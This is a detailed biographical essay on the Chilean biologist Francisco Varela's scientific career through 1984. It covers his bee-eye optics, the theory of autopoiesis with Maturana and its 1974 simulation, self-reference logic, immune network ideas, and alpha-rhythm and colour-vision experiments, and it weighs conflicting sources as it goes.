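# The scientific career of Francisco Varela, from Santiago and Harvard to Paris

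## Study in Santiago and at Harvard, and the work with Maturana, 1964–1973

Francisco J. Varela (1946–2001) was a Chilean biologist who worked on insect vision, the definition of life, the immune system and the human brain. With Humberto Maturana, his teacher in Santiago, he proposed the theory of autopoiesis, which defines a living thing as a system that continuously produces itself. He later co-wrote *The Embodied Mind* (1991), an influential book on cognition, and spent his last years in Paris studying consciousness. The idea that an organism makes its own identity and acts from it runs through his work in all these fields, which few researchers combine.

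Varela drew on cybernetics and argued against cognitivism. Cybernetics, which began in the 1940s, is the study of control, feedback and self-regulation in machines and organisms. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, and the Macy conferences of 1946–1953 brought mathematicians, psychologists and anthropologists into it. Poyser points out in *Emoción y finalidad en los sistemas vivos* that steam engines already had feedback devices, but the older machines produced force and the new ones produced control. By about 1970 some cyberneticians had moved to the "second-order" problem of how to describe a system when the observer is a system of the same kind.

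Cognitivism is the view that thinking is computation over internal symbols that represent the world. In a letter from about 1998 that appears in Observer Web's *Francisco J. Varela*, Varela complained that cognitivism could not explain even walking or seeing an object in a natural setting. But his first papers treat the eye as a device for processing information.

### From medicine to biology

Varela entered the medical school of the Catholic University of Chile in 1964. His curriculum vitae, which Observer Web reproduces, lists medicine until 1966 and biology at the University of Chile from 1965 to 1967. He took his first degree in biology in 1967.

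His teacher there was Maturana, a neurobiologist internationally known for his work with Jerome Lettvin on vision in frogs. According to Thompson (2001), in the obituary *Francisco J. Varela (1946-2001)*, Varela liked to tell the story that he burst into Maturana's office and declared that he wanted "to study the role of mind in the universe", and that Maturana told him he had come to the right place. Varela also studied philosophy at the University of Chile. Fundación Futuro's *Francisco Varela*, a set of teaching cards, names Roberto Torretti as his tutor and adds that Varela thought Torretti decisive in making him a philosopher as well as a biologist.

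The same cards date Varela's first meeting with Maturana to 1970, which cannot be right. Thompson says Varela studied with Maturana before 1967, and they published a paper together on the vertebrate retina in 1970, although Varela did not return to Chile until September of that year.

In 1968 Varela went to Harvard for a doctorate in biology. Maturana had also done graduate work there and, according to Gaian Systems' *Francisco Varela in the Systems Counterculture*, helped create opportunities for him.

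### The eye of the honeybee

An insect's compound eye consists of many small units called ommatidia, each with its own lens and about eight receptor cells beneath it. In the bee these cells join around a central rod, the rhabdom, which contains the light-absorbing pigment. Each ommatidium samples one small patch of the scene, and together the patches form a mosaic. A bee's image is coarser than a human's because its smallest unit is a whole ommatidium rather than a single receptor.

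With Keith Porter, Varela described the fine structure of the honeybee's retina (1969), and alone he described the lamina, the first layer of nerve cells behind it (1970). In *The Optics of the Compound Eye of the Honeybee (Apis mellifera)*, Varela and Wiitanen (1970) measured how strongly each part of the eye bends light, using an interference microscope, and then traced rays through the system on an IBM 7094 computer. They found that the rhabdom and the less refractive zone around it act together as a wave guide, keeping in the light that enters at the tip, much as a glass fibre does. They also calculated what share of the rays entering an ommatidium reaches the rhabdom, and the result agreed well with experiment. They published a further paper (1971) on how the visual fields of neighbouring ommatidia overlap.

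Why should an ommatidium be the size it is? Varela (1971), in *The Vertebrate and the (Insect) Compound Eye in Evolutionary Perspective*, an article reworked from part of the thesis, gave a short derivation. Let $\delta$ be the width of a lens, $r$ the radius of the eye and $\lambda$ the wavelength of light. Neighbouring ommatidia point in directions that differ by an angle of $\delta/r$, so smaller lenses give a finer mosaic. But a small lens also blurs the light by diffraction, through an angle of $1.22\lambda/\delta$, which grows as the lens shrinks. The best width is the one that makes the sum of the two angles smallest:

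$$\frac{1}{r} - \frac{1.22\lambda}{\delta^2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = \sqrt{1.22\,r\lambda}.$$

For a bee's eye with a radius of 1.2 millimetres, in green light, this comes to about 28 micrometres (Varela printed 29). The actual average is 32 micrometres. Varela concluded that natural selection had brought the bee's eye to its optical optimum.

That left the harder problem of why bees have compound eyes, since a camera eye like the vertebrate one would see more sharply and is optically possible at the size of a bee. Varela's answer started with the receptors. In vertebrates the pigment sits in a separate outer part of the cell, so the sensitive parts can pack tightly together. In insects the pigment-bearing membranes need cytoplasm around them, and the rhabdoms take up only 15 per cent of the bee's retinal surface. A single lens would waste most of its light on insensitive tissue,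 whereas a separate lens for each rhabdom wastes little. Varela recognised that squid weaken the argument somewhat, because they have insect-type receptors but a camera eye. He offered two tentative explanations and called the article an invitation to further work.

Rigosi, Warrant and O'Carroll (2021), in *A new, fluorescence-based method for visualizing the pseudopupil and assessing optical acuity*, still described estimates of the honeybee's acuity as disputed after almost a century of attempts.

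### Who supervised the thesis, and how old was he?

Thompson's obituary names Torsten Wiesel, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1981, as director of the thesis, but Palacios and Bacigalupo (2003), in *Francisco Varela (1946-2001)*, name Porter. Porter is the more likely supervisor, perhaps with Wiesel as an adviser, though only the thesis itself could settle it. Porter co-wrote the first bee paper, while Wiesel's name is on none of the publications. Varela signed the optics paper from Harvard's Biological Laboratories in Cambridge, and Wiesel worked across the river at the medical school. Fundación Futuro calls Wiesel one of Varela's favourite professors, and later retellings could easily have turned a favourite professor into a supervisor. However, Thompson was a close collaborator and may have heard it from Varela. In the 1971 article, Varela thanked Maturana and two other colleagues, but neither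 Porter nor Wiesel. The sources also differ on the thesis title, which is "Information processing in the compound eye" in the curriculum vitae but has "Visual processing" in Varela's own reference list of 1971.

Varela was born on 7 September 1946 and arrived in Chile with his doctorate on 2 September 1970, five days before he turned 24. Thompson correctly gives his age as 23, but Palacios and Bacigalupo say 24, as does Gaian Systems.

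### Back in Santiago

Varela had turned down a research post at Harvard and an assistant professorship at another American university to help build a scientific community in Chile. Two days after he arrived, Salvador Allende won the presidential election. In a 1994 preface, quoted in Sáez Rubilar's *El problema de la autopoiesis y los sistemas históricos*, Varela called the election "my second and true graduation". He felt as well prepared as anyone in world science and saw a country with a future to build.

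The University of Chile made him an assistant professor in its Faculty of Sciences, where he taught introductory cell biology until the coup of September 1973 ended the appointment. (Fundación Futuro says he was a full professor from the start, but his curriculum vitae and Palacios and Bacigalupo both give the junior rank.) He was now a colleague of Maturana, who had been describing living things as having a "circular organization". The two men set the nervous system aside for a while to consider the autonomy of a single cell. By the end of 1971 they had a long manuscript in English and had coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self and making. Maturana and Varela (1980) explained in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* that they wanted the word to replace "circular organization".

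### What autopoiesis means

Maturana and Varela called living things machines, meaning only that their organization and the laws of physics are enough to explain them. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. Through their interactions, its components must continuously regenerate the network that produced them. They must also make the machine a concrete unit in space by marking out the region where the network operates.

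The cell is the model case of autopoiesis. Its reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting molecules together so that the reactions can continue. If either fails, so does the other. A car factory also runs a network of production, but it makes cars rather than its own walls and machines, which come from other factories. Maturana and Varela called such systems allopoietic, or "other-making". A virus is not autopoietic either, because a host cell makes its coat and nucleic acid.

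The components' material matters only insofar as it lets them keep these relations going. The definition also leaves out reproduction and evolution, because something must exist as a unit before it can copy itself, and a sterile animal is alive. The usual rival definition makes self-replication and Darwinian evolution the mark of life. Bacteria that metabolize but never divide are alive on Maturana and Varela's definition and doubtful cases on the rival one. Autopoiesis has the advantage of applying to individuals, whereas only populations evolve. But it was hard to persuade biologists in the early 1970s to accept a definition of life with no place for DNA, and Maturana and Varela made it harder by rejecting "code" and "message" as descriptions of what happens in cells, on the grounds that those words belong to the observer.

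Maturana and Varela drew a more general property from autopoiesis, which Varela came to call operational closure. The processes of a closed network depend on and produce one another, so outside events can disturb the network but cannot determine how it responds. A cell is physically open, since it takes in food and gives off waste, but its own organization determines what a given molecule does to it. Poyser quotes a later example from Varela, in which sugar has no value as food until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep itself going.

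Maturana and Varela applied the same reasoning to the brain. In their view, neurons respond to the activity of other neurons, and the senses perturb this activity without supplying pictures of the world. This directly challenged cognitivism and was a sharp change for Varela. The article from his thesis, published the same year as the manuscript, describes eyes as "machinery to process visual information".

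Maturana and Varela then defined a system's cognitive domain as all the interactions it can enter without losing its identity. By this definition, to live is to know. The step from closure to cognition is the weaker one. It works if "knowing" means responding in ways that keep the organism alive, but many people use the word to mean more than a bacterium can do.

### The computer model of 1974

Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe wanted to show that something could satisfy this abstract definition. Their paper, listed as Varela (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, presents a computer simulation of a minimal case. The simulation uses a square grid containing many substrate particles, a catalyst, and links that appear as it runs. Substrate, catalyst and unbonded links move at random, and the particles undergo three kinds of reaction.

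1. **Production.** When two substrate particles lie beside the catalyst, it can turn them into one link.
2. **Bonding.** Neighbouring links can bond. A link can hold two bonds at most, so links form chains, and a chain whose ends meet becomes a closed ring. Bonded links stop moving.
3. **Decay.** Any link, bonded or free, can fall apart into two substrate particles.

One more rule lets substrate pass through a chain of links but blocks the catalyst and free links, so the ring behaves like a membrane. When a ring closes around the catalyst, substrate drifts in, the catalyst turns it into links, and the new links are stuck inside. Eventually a link in the ring decays and leaves a gap. If a free link drifts into the gap and bonds there before the catalyst escapes, the ring is whole again. Over time the ring can replace its parts and still persist, as the definition requires.

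Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, returned to this model in the 1990s. He wrote in The Observer, a newsletter on autopoietic theory, that the self-copying automata he had been studying lacked any proper autonomy, and that he planned to revisit the original simulation. When McMullin and Varela rebuilt it in 1997, the published rules did not work. Free links inside the ring bonded to one another and stopped moving, so they were not available to repair a gap. The original program turned out to contain a rule, omitted from the 1974 paper, that prevents a free link from bonding while it is next to an intact stretch of chain. Once this rule was restored, the free links stayed loose until there was a broken end to attach to, and the ring repaired itself.

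The 1974 result was real, but nobody could have reproduced it from the paper because it depended on a rule that Varela and his colleagues had not thought worth reporting. The model also regenerates its boundary but not all of its parts, since the catalyst never decays and nothing in the system makes it. A strict reader of the definition could therefore refuse to call the model autopoietic.

Varela (1997) defended artificial life research in general as "validation by construction", in contrast to physics, which relies mainly on prediction. By that standard, the model shows that a few local rules can maintain a boundary, but it cannot show that real cells are alive for this reason.

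### Getting it into print

Publishers and journals abroad refused the 1971 manuscript. The University of Chile then had Carmen Cienfuegos translate it, and Editorial Universitaria published it in Santiago as *De máquinas y seres vivos* ("On Machines and Living Beings"). The year of publication is uncertain. The copyright page of *Autopoiesis and Cognition* has 1972, Thompson and Poyser give 1973, and the abstract of a recent translation of Maturana's 1994 preface has 1974. A copyright of 1972 and publication in 1973 would fit most of the evidence.

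The first enthusiastic readers were outside biology. In January 1972 Varela took the manuscript to Mexico to show the social critic Ivan Illich, who read it overnight and told him that he and Maturana had put autonomy at the centre of science. Another reader was Stafford Beer, a British specialist in management cybernetics, in Santiago. Fernando Flores had hired Beer for Allende's government to design Cybersyn, a communication and control system for the Chilean economy modelled on the nervous system. Beer wrote the book's preface. Varela remembered asking him for it, but according to Poyser, Beer offered.

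Beer agreed with Maturana and Varela about identity and about purpose, which they treated as an observer's interpretation, but their attack on "code" and "information" disconcerted him. They had left open whether human societies are biological systems. Beer declared that they are and that the book proved it. He argued that any social institution is autopoietic because it survives while its appearance and apparent purpose change. Varela was sceptical then and remained so. In 1994 he called this kind of extension an abuse of language. "Network of production" and "boundary" have fairly precise meanings in the theory, and he thought they lost those meanings once the network became people interacting and the membrane became the edge of a group. The objection is fair, since Beer's argument rests on survival, which is a much weaker condition than producing one's own components and boundary.

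The theory reached scientists abroad through Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born cybernetician who directed the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster and Maturana had been friends since the 1960s. *Cybernetics in Chile* traces a change in systems science to their friendship and identifies 1968–1973 as the most important years. Varela never worked at the laboratory but visited it fairly often. Von Foerster helped refine the paper on the computer model and arranged its publication with the editors of *BioSystems*, where it appeared in 1974 as the first account of autopoiesis in an English-language journal. The laboratory issued the English text of the book as a typescript in 1975. That text was not published commercially until 1980, when the Dutch publisher Reidel included it in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* with an earlier essay by Maturana alone.

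### Whose idea was it?

Maturana and Varela wrote separate prefaces for the second Chilean edition, published in 1994. In *Commentary on the Separate Prologues by Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela*, Paucar-Caceres and Harnden (2011) introduced these prefaces to English readers as an example of how personal and social circumstances shape a scientific idea.

Maturana and Varela start their accounts in different places. Maturana's preface begins around 1960, when a student asked him what exactly had started when life started, and he had no answer. It then follows his own thinking through "self-referred" systems to autopoiesis. In this account, the problem was a decade old when Varela came back from Harvard, and most of the work toward solving it was Maturana's. Varela wrote more about the setting: the return to Chile in 1970, Allende's election, and the cybernetic ideas that had given him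 and Maturana the tools to treat autonomy systematically. He reused much of the text two years later in a tribute to von Foerster.

These versions are compatible, and the publications make it possible to divide the credit roughly. The idea that living things have a circular organization was Maturana's, and he had written about it before Varela returned. In his introduction to the 1980 edition, Maturana also claimed the word "autopoiesis". They developed the definition in terms of the cell together after September 1970. Varela is listed first on the paper about the computer model and on a short 1973 article about mechanism in biology, and Maturana is listed first on the book. The mathematics of self-reference and the general theory of autonomy, which Observer Web lists among Varela's own contributions, appeared from 1975 onwards, after he had left Chile.

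## Exile in Costa Rica and the United States, 1973–1980

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean armed forces under Augusto Pinochet overthrew Allende's government. Varela had strongly supported Allende, and according to Thompson's obituary, *Francisco J. Varela (1946-2001)*, the coup forced him to flee the country with his family. The obituary mentions no arrest or personal threat, but the treatment of other scientists was reason enough to leave.

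Gutiérrez (2023), in *Ciencias, golpe de Estado y dictadura en Chile*, describes several cases of scientists persecuted after the coup. Romilio Espejo, a biochemist, had, like Varela, returned from the United States in 1970. Two weeks after the coup, the regime arrested him at work, accused him of plotting bacteriological warfare and tortured him. Juan Rosendo Chacón, a young immunologist at the University of Chile, disappeared after his arrest in July 1974. At the same university, academics who had "fought" Marxism ran inquiries into left-wing colleagues, and some staff informed on people seeking asylum in embassies.

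Luis Izquierdo reported in *Nature* that the University of Chile had lost 30 per cent of its teachers by January 1975. Varela's own Faculty of Sciences had employed just over 123 academics, and 60 of them had left the country. Gutiérrez names Varela among the exiles and adds that nobody has yet counted them systematically. Osvaldo Cori, president of the Academy of Sciences, told foreign colleagues in 1975 that academics were leaving mainly because of salaries. Pay was poor, but that does not explain the arrests, and the Academy was the only scientific body the regime tolerated.

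### Was there a post in Costa Rica?

The family went first to Costa Rica, but there is no evidence that Varela held a post there. The list of his appointments on Observer Web goes straight from Santiago in 1973 to Denver in 1974, and Palacios and Bacigalupo do not mention Costa Rica.

Varela could have found work in Costa Rica. The Universidad Nacional had opened in 1973 and wanted foreign specialists to set up its departments, and its rector travelled to Chile that December to recruit them. In *Insertarse, adaptarse y construir*, Ramírez-Hernández (2021) counted 89 Chileans on the staff there and 98 at the older University of Costa Rica, and does not mention Varela. But the counts include only people who worked for more than six months without a break, so they would miss someone who taught for a single term. Varela probably took refuge in Costa Rica for a few months while he looked for a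 job elsewhere.

### Denver or Boulder?

From 1974 to 1978 Varela was an assistant professor at the University of Colorado Medical School, where he taught histology and cell biology and, from 1975, a research seminar in neuroscience. The obituary and the appointments list place him in Denver, but Palacios and Bacigalupo say he settled in nearby Boulder. The medical school was in Denver, so he must have worked there, but he may well have lived in Boulder. Keith Porter, his probable thesis supervisor, had moved from Harvard to the university's Boulder campus and may have helped him find the job. The Tibetan teacher Chögyam Trungpa founded a Buddhist institute in Boulder in 1974, and Palacios and Bacigalupo date Varela's serious involvement in Buddhism to "his years in Boulder".

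### How an insect feels its own legs

Varela did his laboratory work in Colorado with David Moran, a specialist in electron microscopy. They studied mechanoreceptors, the sensory cells that turn movement or pressure into nerve signals. In their earlier 1971 paper, *Microtubules and Sensory Transduction*, they found that the receptors stopped responding when treated with drugs that break up microtubules, the stiff protein tubes that pack the tip of the cell.

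Many of the experiments used campaniform sensilla, tiny domes in a cockroach's outer shell, each with the tip of a nerve cell beneath it. When the leg carries a load, the shell strains and the dome presses on the tip. Moran, Varela and two colleagues (1976) studied cockroaches about to moult to find out whether the signal starts at the tip or further down the cell. At that stage the animal has two shells, one inside the other, with fluid between them, and the nerve cell sends a long, thin extension across the gap to the dome in the old shell. Pressing the old dome still excited the cell, so pressure probably became a signal at the far end of the extension, and a pinch from the dome was the likely trigger.

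A companion study (1977) examined a stretch receptor in the grasshopper's leg. Each of its cells has a cilium, a hair-like projection, and Moran, Varela and Rowley argued that the cilium plays an active part in producing the signal rather than just passing on a pull. With Sasha Zill, they also traced how the cockroach's domes affect its leg muscles. Their 1981 paper described reflexes that help the leg resist a load, an example of the kind of negative feedback cybernetics began with.

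The microtubule idea was partly right. Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Ankyrin Repeats Convey Force to Gate the NOMPC Mechanotransduction Channel*, found that a springy part of a fruit fly ion channel tethers it to the microtubules, and that force on this tether opens the channel. The microtubules act as an anchor, while the channel converts the force into an electrical signal.

All this was conventional physiology. It fits awkwardly with Varela's theory, in which the senses only perturb a closed nervous system, but does not contradict it. The theory is about what the rest of the network does after pressure sets off a receptor, not the physics of how that happens.

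### A calculus for self-reference

Varela wanted a mathematics for the circular organization of the cell, and circles cause trouble in ordinary logic. Take the equation

$$f = \neg f,$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $f$ must be either true (1) or false (0). If $f$ is 1, the equation makes it 0; if $f$ is 0, the equation makes it 1. "This sentence is false" behaves in the same way. Bertrand Russell had dealt with such cases by forbidding them. Varela thought that circularity was what distinguished living things, so he preferred to let them in.

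*A Calculus for Self-Reference* (1975) builds on George Spencer-Brown's *Laws of Form* (1969), which derives logic from the act of drawing a boundary between an inside and an outside. The book was hard going. Gaian Systems recounts that Stewart Brand, editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, could not make sense of it and turned to von Foerster for a review. Spencer-Brown had allowed an expression to re-enter itself. Varela gave the result a value of its own, the "autonomous" value, written here as $a$. If "or" is written $\lor$, its main rules are

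$$\neg a = a, \qquad a \lor a = a, \qquad 1 \lor a = 1, \qquad 0 \lor a = a.$$

Now $f = \neg f$ has a solution, $f = a$, and no contradiction follows. But "$p$ or not $p$" is no longer always true, because when $p$ is $a$, the whole expression is also $a$. Varela showed in 1979 that the system can be read as a three-valued logic.

The equation can also be read as an instruction to carry out repeatedly. Starting with 0 gives 1, then 0, then 1, without end, so the paradox becomes an oscillation in time. Varela and the mathematician Louis Kauffman developed this reading in *Form Dynamics* (1980). The sequences 0101… and 1010… are opposites, and joining them with "or" gives 1111…, which restores the lost law. The single value $a$ had stood for both sequences without distinguishing them.

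In *Flaws of Form* (1979), Paul Cull and William Frank argued that Spencer-Brown's calculus was Boolean algebra in an obscure notation and did not solve the problem of self-reference. Varela's extension does more than relabel Boolean algebra, since it drops one of that algebra's laws. Its contribution to biology is less clear. The circular processes in a cell are causal, and ordinary equations for chemical reactions describe them without any paradox. The calculus shows that one can reason consistently about self-reference, but it implies nothing about a particular cell.

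### The immune system as a closed network

In Colorado Varela also began to work with Nelson Vaz, a Brazilian immunologist. The dominant theory of immunity was Macfarlane Burnet's clonal selection, which held that the body makes lymphocytes with a huge variety of receptors, eliminates those that would attack its own tissues, and keeps the others to fight invaders. In this theory, the immune system's task is to tell self from non-self.

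*Self and Non-sense* (Vaz and Varela, 1978) rejected the idea that the immune system recognises anything as foreign. It built on a recent proposal by Niels Jerne that antibodies bind to one another as well as to foreign molecules, and so form a network. Such a network would be active all the time, with or without an infection. Vaz and Varela treated it as operationally closed. A foreign molecule could disturb it only by resembling something the network already interacted with, and a molecule that resembled nothing in it would have no effect, which is the "non-sense" of the title. On this account, the immune system maintains the body's molecular identity, and what immunologists call a response is the network compensating for a disturbance.

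The immune response to food supports the theory. Animals eat foreign protein every day, and an animal that has eaten a protein often reacts only weakly to a later injection of it, an effect Vaz had studied. A system built to attack whatever is foreign should not behave like this. Vaccination is harder for the theory to explain, because a vaccine produces a strong, specific and lasting response, which clonal selection explains simply. The 1978 paper offered no new experiments and appeared in *Medical Hypotheses*, a journal founded to print speculative ideas without peer review. Varela returned to the subject with experimental immunologists in the 1980s.

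### Bateson, Lindisfarne and Buddhist practice

By 1976 Varela had readers outside science. *CoEvolution Quarterly*, Stewart Brand's new magazine for the American counterculture, printed an interview with him that summer and his paper "Not One, Not Two" in the autumn. The paper came from a conference on the mind–body problem that involved Heinz von Foerster and Gregory Bateson, an English-born anthropologist who had taken part in the Macy conferences.

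Varela proposed pairing a thing with the process that gives rise to it, instead of treating pairs such as mind and body, or whole and parts, as opposites at the same level. A whole, for example, is paired with the interactions among its parts, and neither side can replace the other. He also wrote that "a change in experience (being) is as necessary as change in understanding". Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, sees this remark as the start of Varela's conviction, which he held until his death, that the mind–body problem is a problem of lived experience as well as of theory.

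Evan Thompson met Varela in August 1977 at a week-long conference in Southampton, New York. The Lindisfarne Association, an institute that Thompson's parents had founded, hosted the conference, and Bateson chaired its eight participants. Thompson, not quite 15, listened to Varela argue with the physicist David Finkelstein about how logic relates to natural systems, but could not follow the argument. In *The Embodied Mind*, a blog post about the book they later wrote together, Thompson recalls that Varela was Lindisfarne's scholar in residence in Manhattan in 1978 and became "a combination of uncle and older brother". In reply to a reader, he adds that Varela in those years spoke of Maturana, Bateson and the psychologist Jean Piaget as especially important to him.

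Lindisfarne also published Varela's "Reflections on the Chilean Civil War" (1979). His widow, Amy Cohen Varela, discusses these reflections in the Mind & Life Podcast episode *The Power of Undoing* (2022), where the host connects them to present-day polarization. In an undated remark on Observer Web, Varela hoped people might agree "that their current reality is A reality" and not the only one. After 1973, the idea that knowledge depends on the observer also had a political meaning for him.

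Varela had taken up Tibetan Buddhist meditation by the middle of the decade. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, indicates that Trungpa was his teacher. Palacios and Bacigalupo call the practice a turning point that structured his thinking from then on. That is probably true of his later career, but his technical papers of the 1970s show little Buddhist influence. "Not One, Not Two" is the main exception. According to Thompson, Varela had also studied Heidegger carefully early on, but this did not show in his writing until *The Embodied Mind*.

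### *Principles of Biological Autonomy*

Varela brought most of this theoretical work together in the book *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979). According to Thompson, he finished it at Lindisfarne while doing research at New York University in 1978. The university post is dated 1979–1980 in the appointments list, so he may have worked there informally at first.

The book begins with a contrast between control and autonomy. An engineer who controls a machine gives it an input, expects a certain output, and treats any other output as an error. Varela thought that dealing with an autonomous system is more like a conversation, where what one says does not fix the reply and a bad outcome is a misunderstanding. He argued that cybernetics and biology had developed the idea of control in detail and neglected autonomy.

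Varela next generalised autopoiesis. He rejected Beer's extension of the word to social institutions but agreed that cells are not the only systems with an identity of their own, so he separated two ideas that the 1971 manuscript had treated as one. Autopoiesis requires a physical boundary and applies to cells and perhaps to organisms. Autonomy requires only operational closure, which Varela at the time called "organizational", that makes the system a recognisable unit in whatever domain its processes occupy.

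The domain need not be physical space. The nervous system is a closed network of neural activity, though it does not manufacture its neurons, and the immune system is a closed network of molecular interactions with no membrane around it. Varela's "closure thesis" holds that every autonomous system is closed in this way. The thesis can be tested against cases but not proved, because it links the informal notion of autonomy to the more exact notion of closure.

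Part II of the book supplies the formal tools, including the calculus and a more general idea, the eigenbehaviour. If $F$ stands for one round of a system's interactions, an eigenbehaviour is a state $x$ with

$$x = F(x),$$

so that another round reproduces it. Pressing the cosine key of a calculator again and again gives a simple example: whatever the starting number, the display settles at about 0.739 (in radians). The stable value comes from the operation and not from the input, which is how Varela wanted to think about the identity of a living system.

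He also softened his earlier rejection of "code" and "message" as descriptions of cell processes. Schweitzer Online's listing for the new annotated edition of *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (2025) still includes "the Dispensability of Information" among the chapter titles, but the following chapter is about symbolic explanations and when they are admissible. He accepted talk of a genetic code as shorthand for a regular chain of chemical events, provided that the chain could be spelled out. This was a sensible retreat, because it let him keep his criticism of information as a substance that cells pick up from outside without asking biologists to give up a useful vocabulary.

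The general theory is weak because its closure condition is too easy to meet. The rules of a board game refer to one another and mark out a recognisable unit, yet nobody would call chess autonomous in the way a bacterium is. Thompson now defines an autonomous system as a *precarious* one with operational closure. In a precarious system, each process would run down if the others stopped supporting it, which is true of cells but not of board games. The theory needs this extra condition, which comes from later work with Ezequiel Di Paolo.

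Di Paolo and Thompson edited the new edition of *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, which MIT Press published in May 2025 with the original text unchanged. Penguin Random House, its distributor, advertises an introductory essay for each of the three parts and more than 220 marginal notes linking passages to later research and current debates. The edition also has a general introduction, "A Message from the Margins", and a foreword by Amy Cohen Varela. The publicity mentions no corrections to Varela's argument or mathematics, so the edition is best described as a commentary. This guidance should help readers, since the book covers immunology, logic and epistemology and has a "remarkably motley structure", according to Mind & Life Europe's announcement of a launch event, *Principles of Biological Autonomy Panel* (2025).

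### Alpha rhythm and the perceptual moment

At New York University, Varela was a research associate professor in the Brain Research Laboratories, where he worked with E. Roy John on human brain waves. One of these, the alpha rhythm, is an electrical oscillation of about ten cycles a second, strongest over the back of the head. One old idea was that it divides vision into frames of about a tenth of a second, so that two events in the same frame look simultaneous.

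In *Perceptual Framing and Cortical Alpha Rhythm* (1981), Varela, Toro, John and Schwartz tested whether the phase of the brain's alpha rhythm affects how people see two small lights flashed one after the other. When the gap between flashes is very short, people see them as simultaneous; with a slightly longer gap they see one light moving, and with a longer gap still, two separate flashes. The experimenters chose a gap at which a person's answers varied from trial to trial, then recorded the alpha rhythm and used it to trigger the lights at a chosen point in the cycle. Although the gap stayed the same, people mostly reported simultaneous lights at one phase and mostly did not at the opposite phase.

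The same stimulus had different effects depending on what the brain was already doing, which was the closest Varela had come to experimental evidence for closure in the human brain. Thompson uses such findings to argue that stimuli "modulate" brain activity without driving it. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objected in an online exchange that "modulating" and "driving" might be two names for the same effect. The objection has some force, because a computer's response to an input also depends on its current state.

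Varela published a follow-up with Gho in 1989, but independent tests came much later, and their results are mixed. In *The Phase of Pre-stimulus Alpha Oscillations Influences the Visual Perception of Stimulus Timing*, Milton and Pleydell-Pearce (2016) also found that judgements of simultaneity varied with alpha phase. They were unsure whether this meant that perception comes in frames, because the rhythm could instead make neurons alternately more and less excitable. Other researchers tested a related prediction, that people with faster alpha rhythms should be able to tell flashes apart at shorter gaps. Samaha and Postle (2015) found such a link in *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*. Buergers and Noppeney (2022) tested twenty people over several days for *The Role of Alpha Oscillations in Temporal Binding Within and Across the Senses*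 and found no such link. There is some independent evidence that alpha phase influences what people see, but the idea that alpha divides vision into frames remains unproven.

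## Return to Chile and the first years in Paris, 1980–1991

Varela returned to the University of Chile in 1980 as professor of biology. Pinochet was still in power, and the coup had badly depleted the Faculty of Sciences. Varela taught neurobiology and ran a laboratory. It attracted bright students who later did well in neuroscience, according to Palacios and Bacigalupo. They put his stay at about four years, but his curriculum vitae lists the post until 1985. He probably kept it through 1984, when he was in Frankfurt.

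### How birds see colour

The laboratory worked mainly on colour vision, which Maturana had studied in pigeons in the 1960s. Rolf Behncke writes in the preface to Maturana and Varela's *El árbol del conocimiento* (2003) that the pigeon experiments made Maturana doubt whether science describes a world independent of the observer.

A cone, the receptor cell for colour, signals how much light it has caught but not which wavelengths the light contained. If $I(\lambda)$ is the illumination at each wavelength, $R(\lambda)$ the share a surface reflects and $S_i(\lambda)$ the sensitivity of cone type $i$, the catch is

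$$q_i = \int I(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_i(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

Humans have three types of cone, so the eye reduces the light from every surface to three numbers, and two surfaces that reflect very different light can look identical. Birds have at least four types, and most of their cones also contain a coloured oil droplet that filters the light. A pigeon can therefore distinguish some surfaces that look the same to a person.

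In Santiago, Varela and Maturana recorded from the quail's geniculate, a visual relay in the brain. In 1982 they reported colour-opponent cells there, which are excited by light from one part of the spectrum and inhibited by light from another. In 1984, with Vivian Budnik and Jorge Mpodozis, they published a map of the oil droplets and output cells across the quail's retina.

Later, in Paris, Varela and Adrián Palacios tested which colours pigeons could distinguish. In these experiments a bird learns to peck at one light and not another, and the experimenter looks for mixtures that it cannot tell from a single wavelength. The number of lights needed to match any colour shows how many cone types the bird uses to see colour. Varela and Palacios tested the long wavelengths first (1990) and then the rest of the spectrum into the near ultraviolet (1992). With Evan Thompson, they argued that pigeons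 need at least four lights and perhaps five.

Varela could be touchy about colour vision. In *The Emergent Self* (2001), a reprinted interview with comments by colleagues, the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge recalls that Varela angrily corrected him on a drive through Italy for saying that people see the same colours in birds as birds do.

### *The Tree of Knowledge*

Varela also resumed his theoretical work with Maturana. They wrote *El árbol del conocimiento* for a programme of the Organization of American States on communication between cultures. Palacios and Bacigalupo, like Fundación Futuro, date the book to 1985, but its copyright date is 1984 and Behncke signed the preface in Santiago in January of that year. The English translation, *The Tree of Knowledge*, followed in 1987.

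The ten chapters go from the cell through heredity, evolution, the nervous system and society to language, then return to the opening question of how people know anything. Maturana and Varela begin with what they call the temptation of certainty, the habit of assuming that things are as they look. They invite the reader to find the eye's blind spot. With one eye closed and the page at the right distance, a printed dot disappears and the reader sees unbroken paper where it was. The exercise shows that people fail to notice gaps in their own vision. It gives weaker support to the claim that there is no independent world to compare with experience, since the reader discovers the gap by moving the page and finding the dot still there.

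The book also popularised a view of evolution that Maturana and Varela called natural drift, in which natural selection removes organisms that cannot survive or reproduce but does not push the others towards an ideal design. Many body plans are good enough, and a lineage drifts among them. But the close fit of the formula from Varela's own earlier work on the bee's eye is good evidence that selection does optimise some traits. Natural drift is more plausible as a warning against assuming that every trait is optimal than as a general account of evolution.

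### Frankfurt, 1984

Varela spent 1984 at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, where he worked with the neurophysiologist Wolf Singer on binocular rivalry. If one eye sees vertical stripes and the other horizontal ones, the person sees the two patterns alternate every few seconds rather than merge into a grid, although the images do not change.

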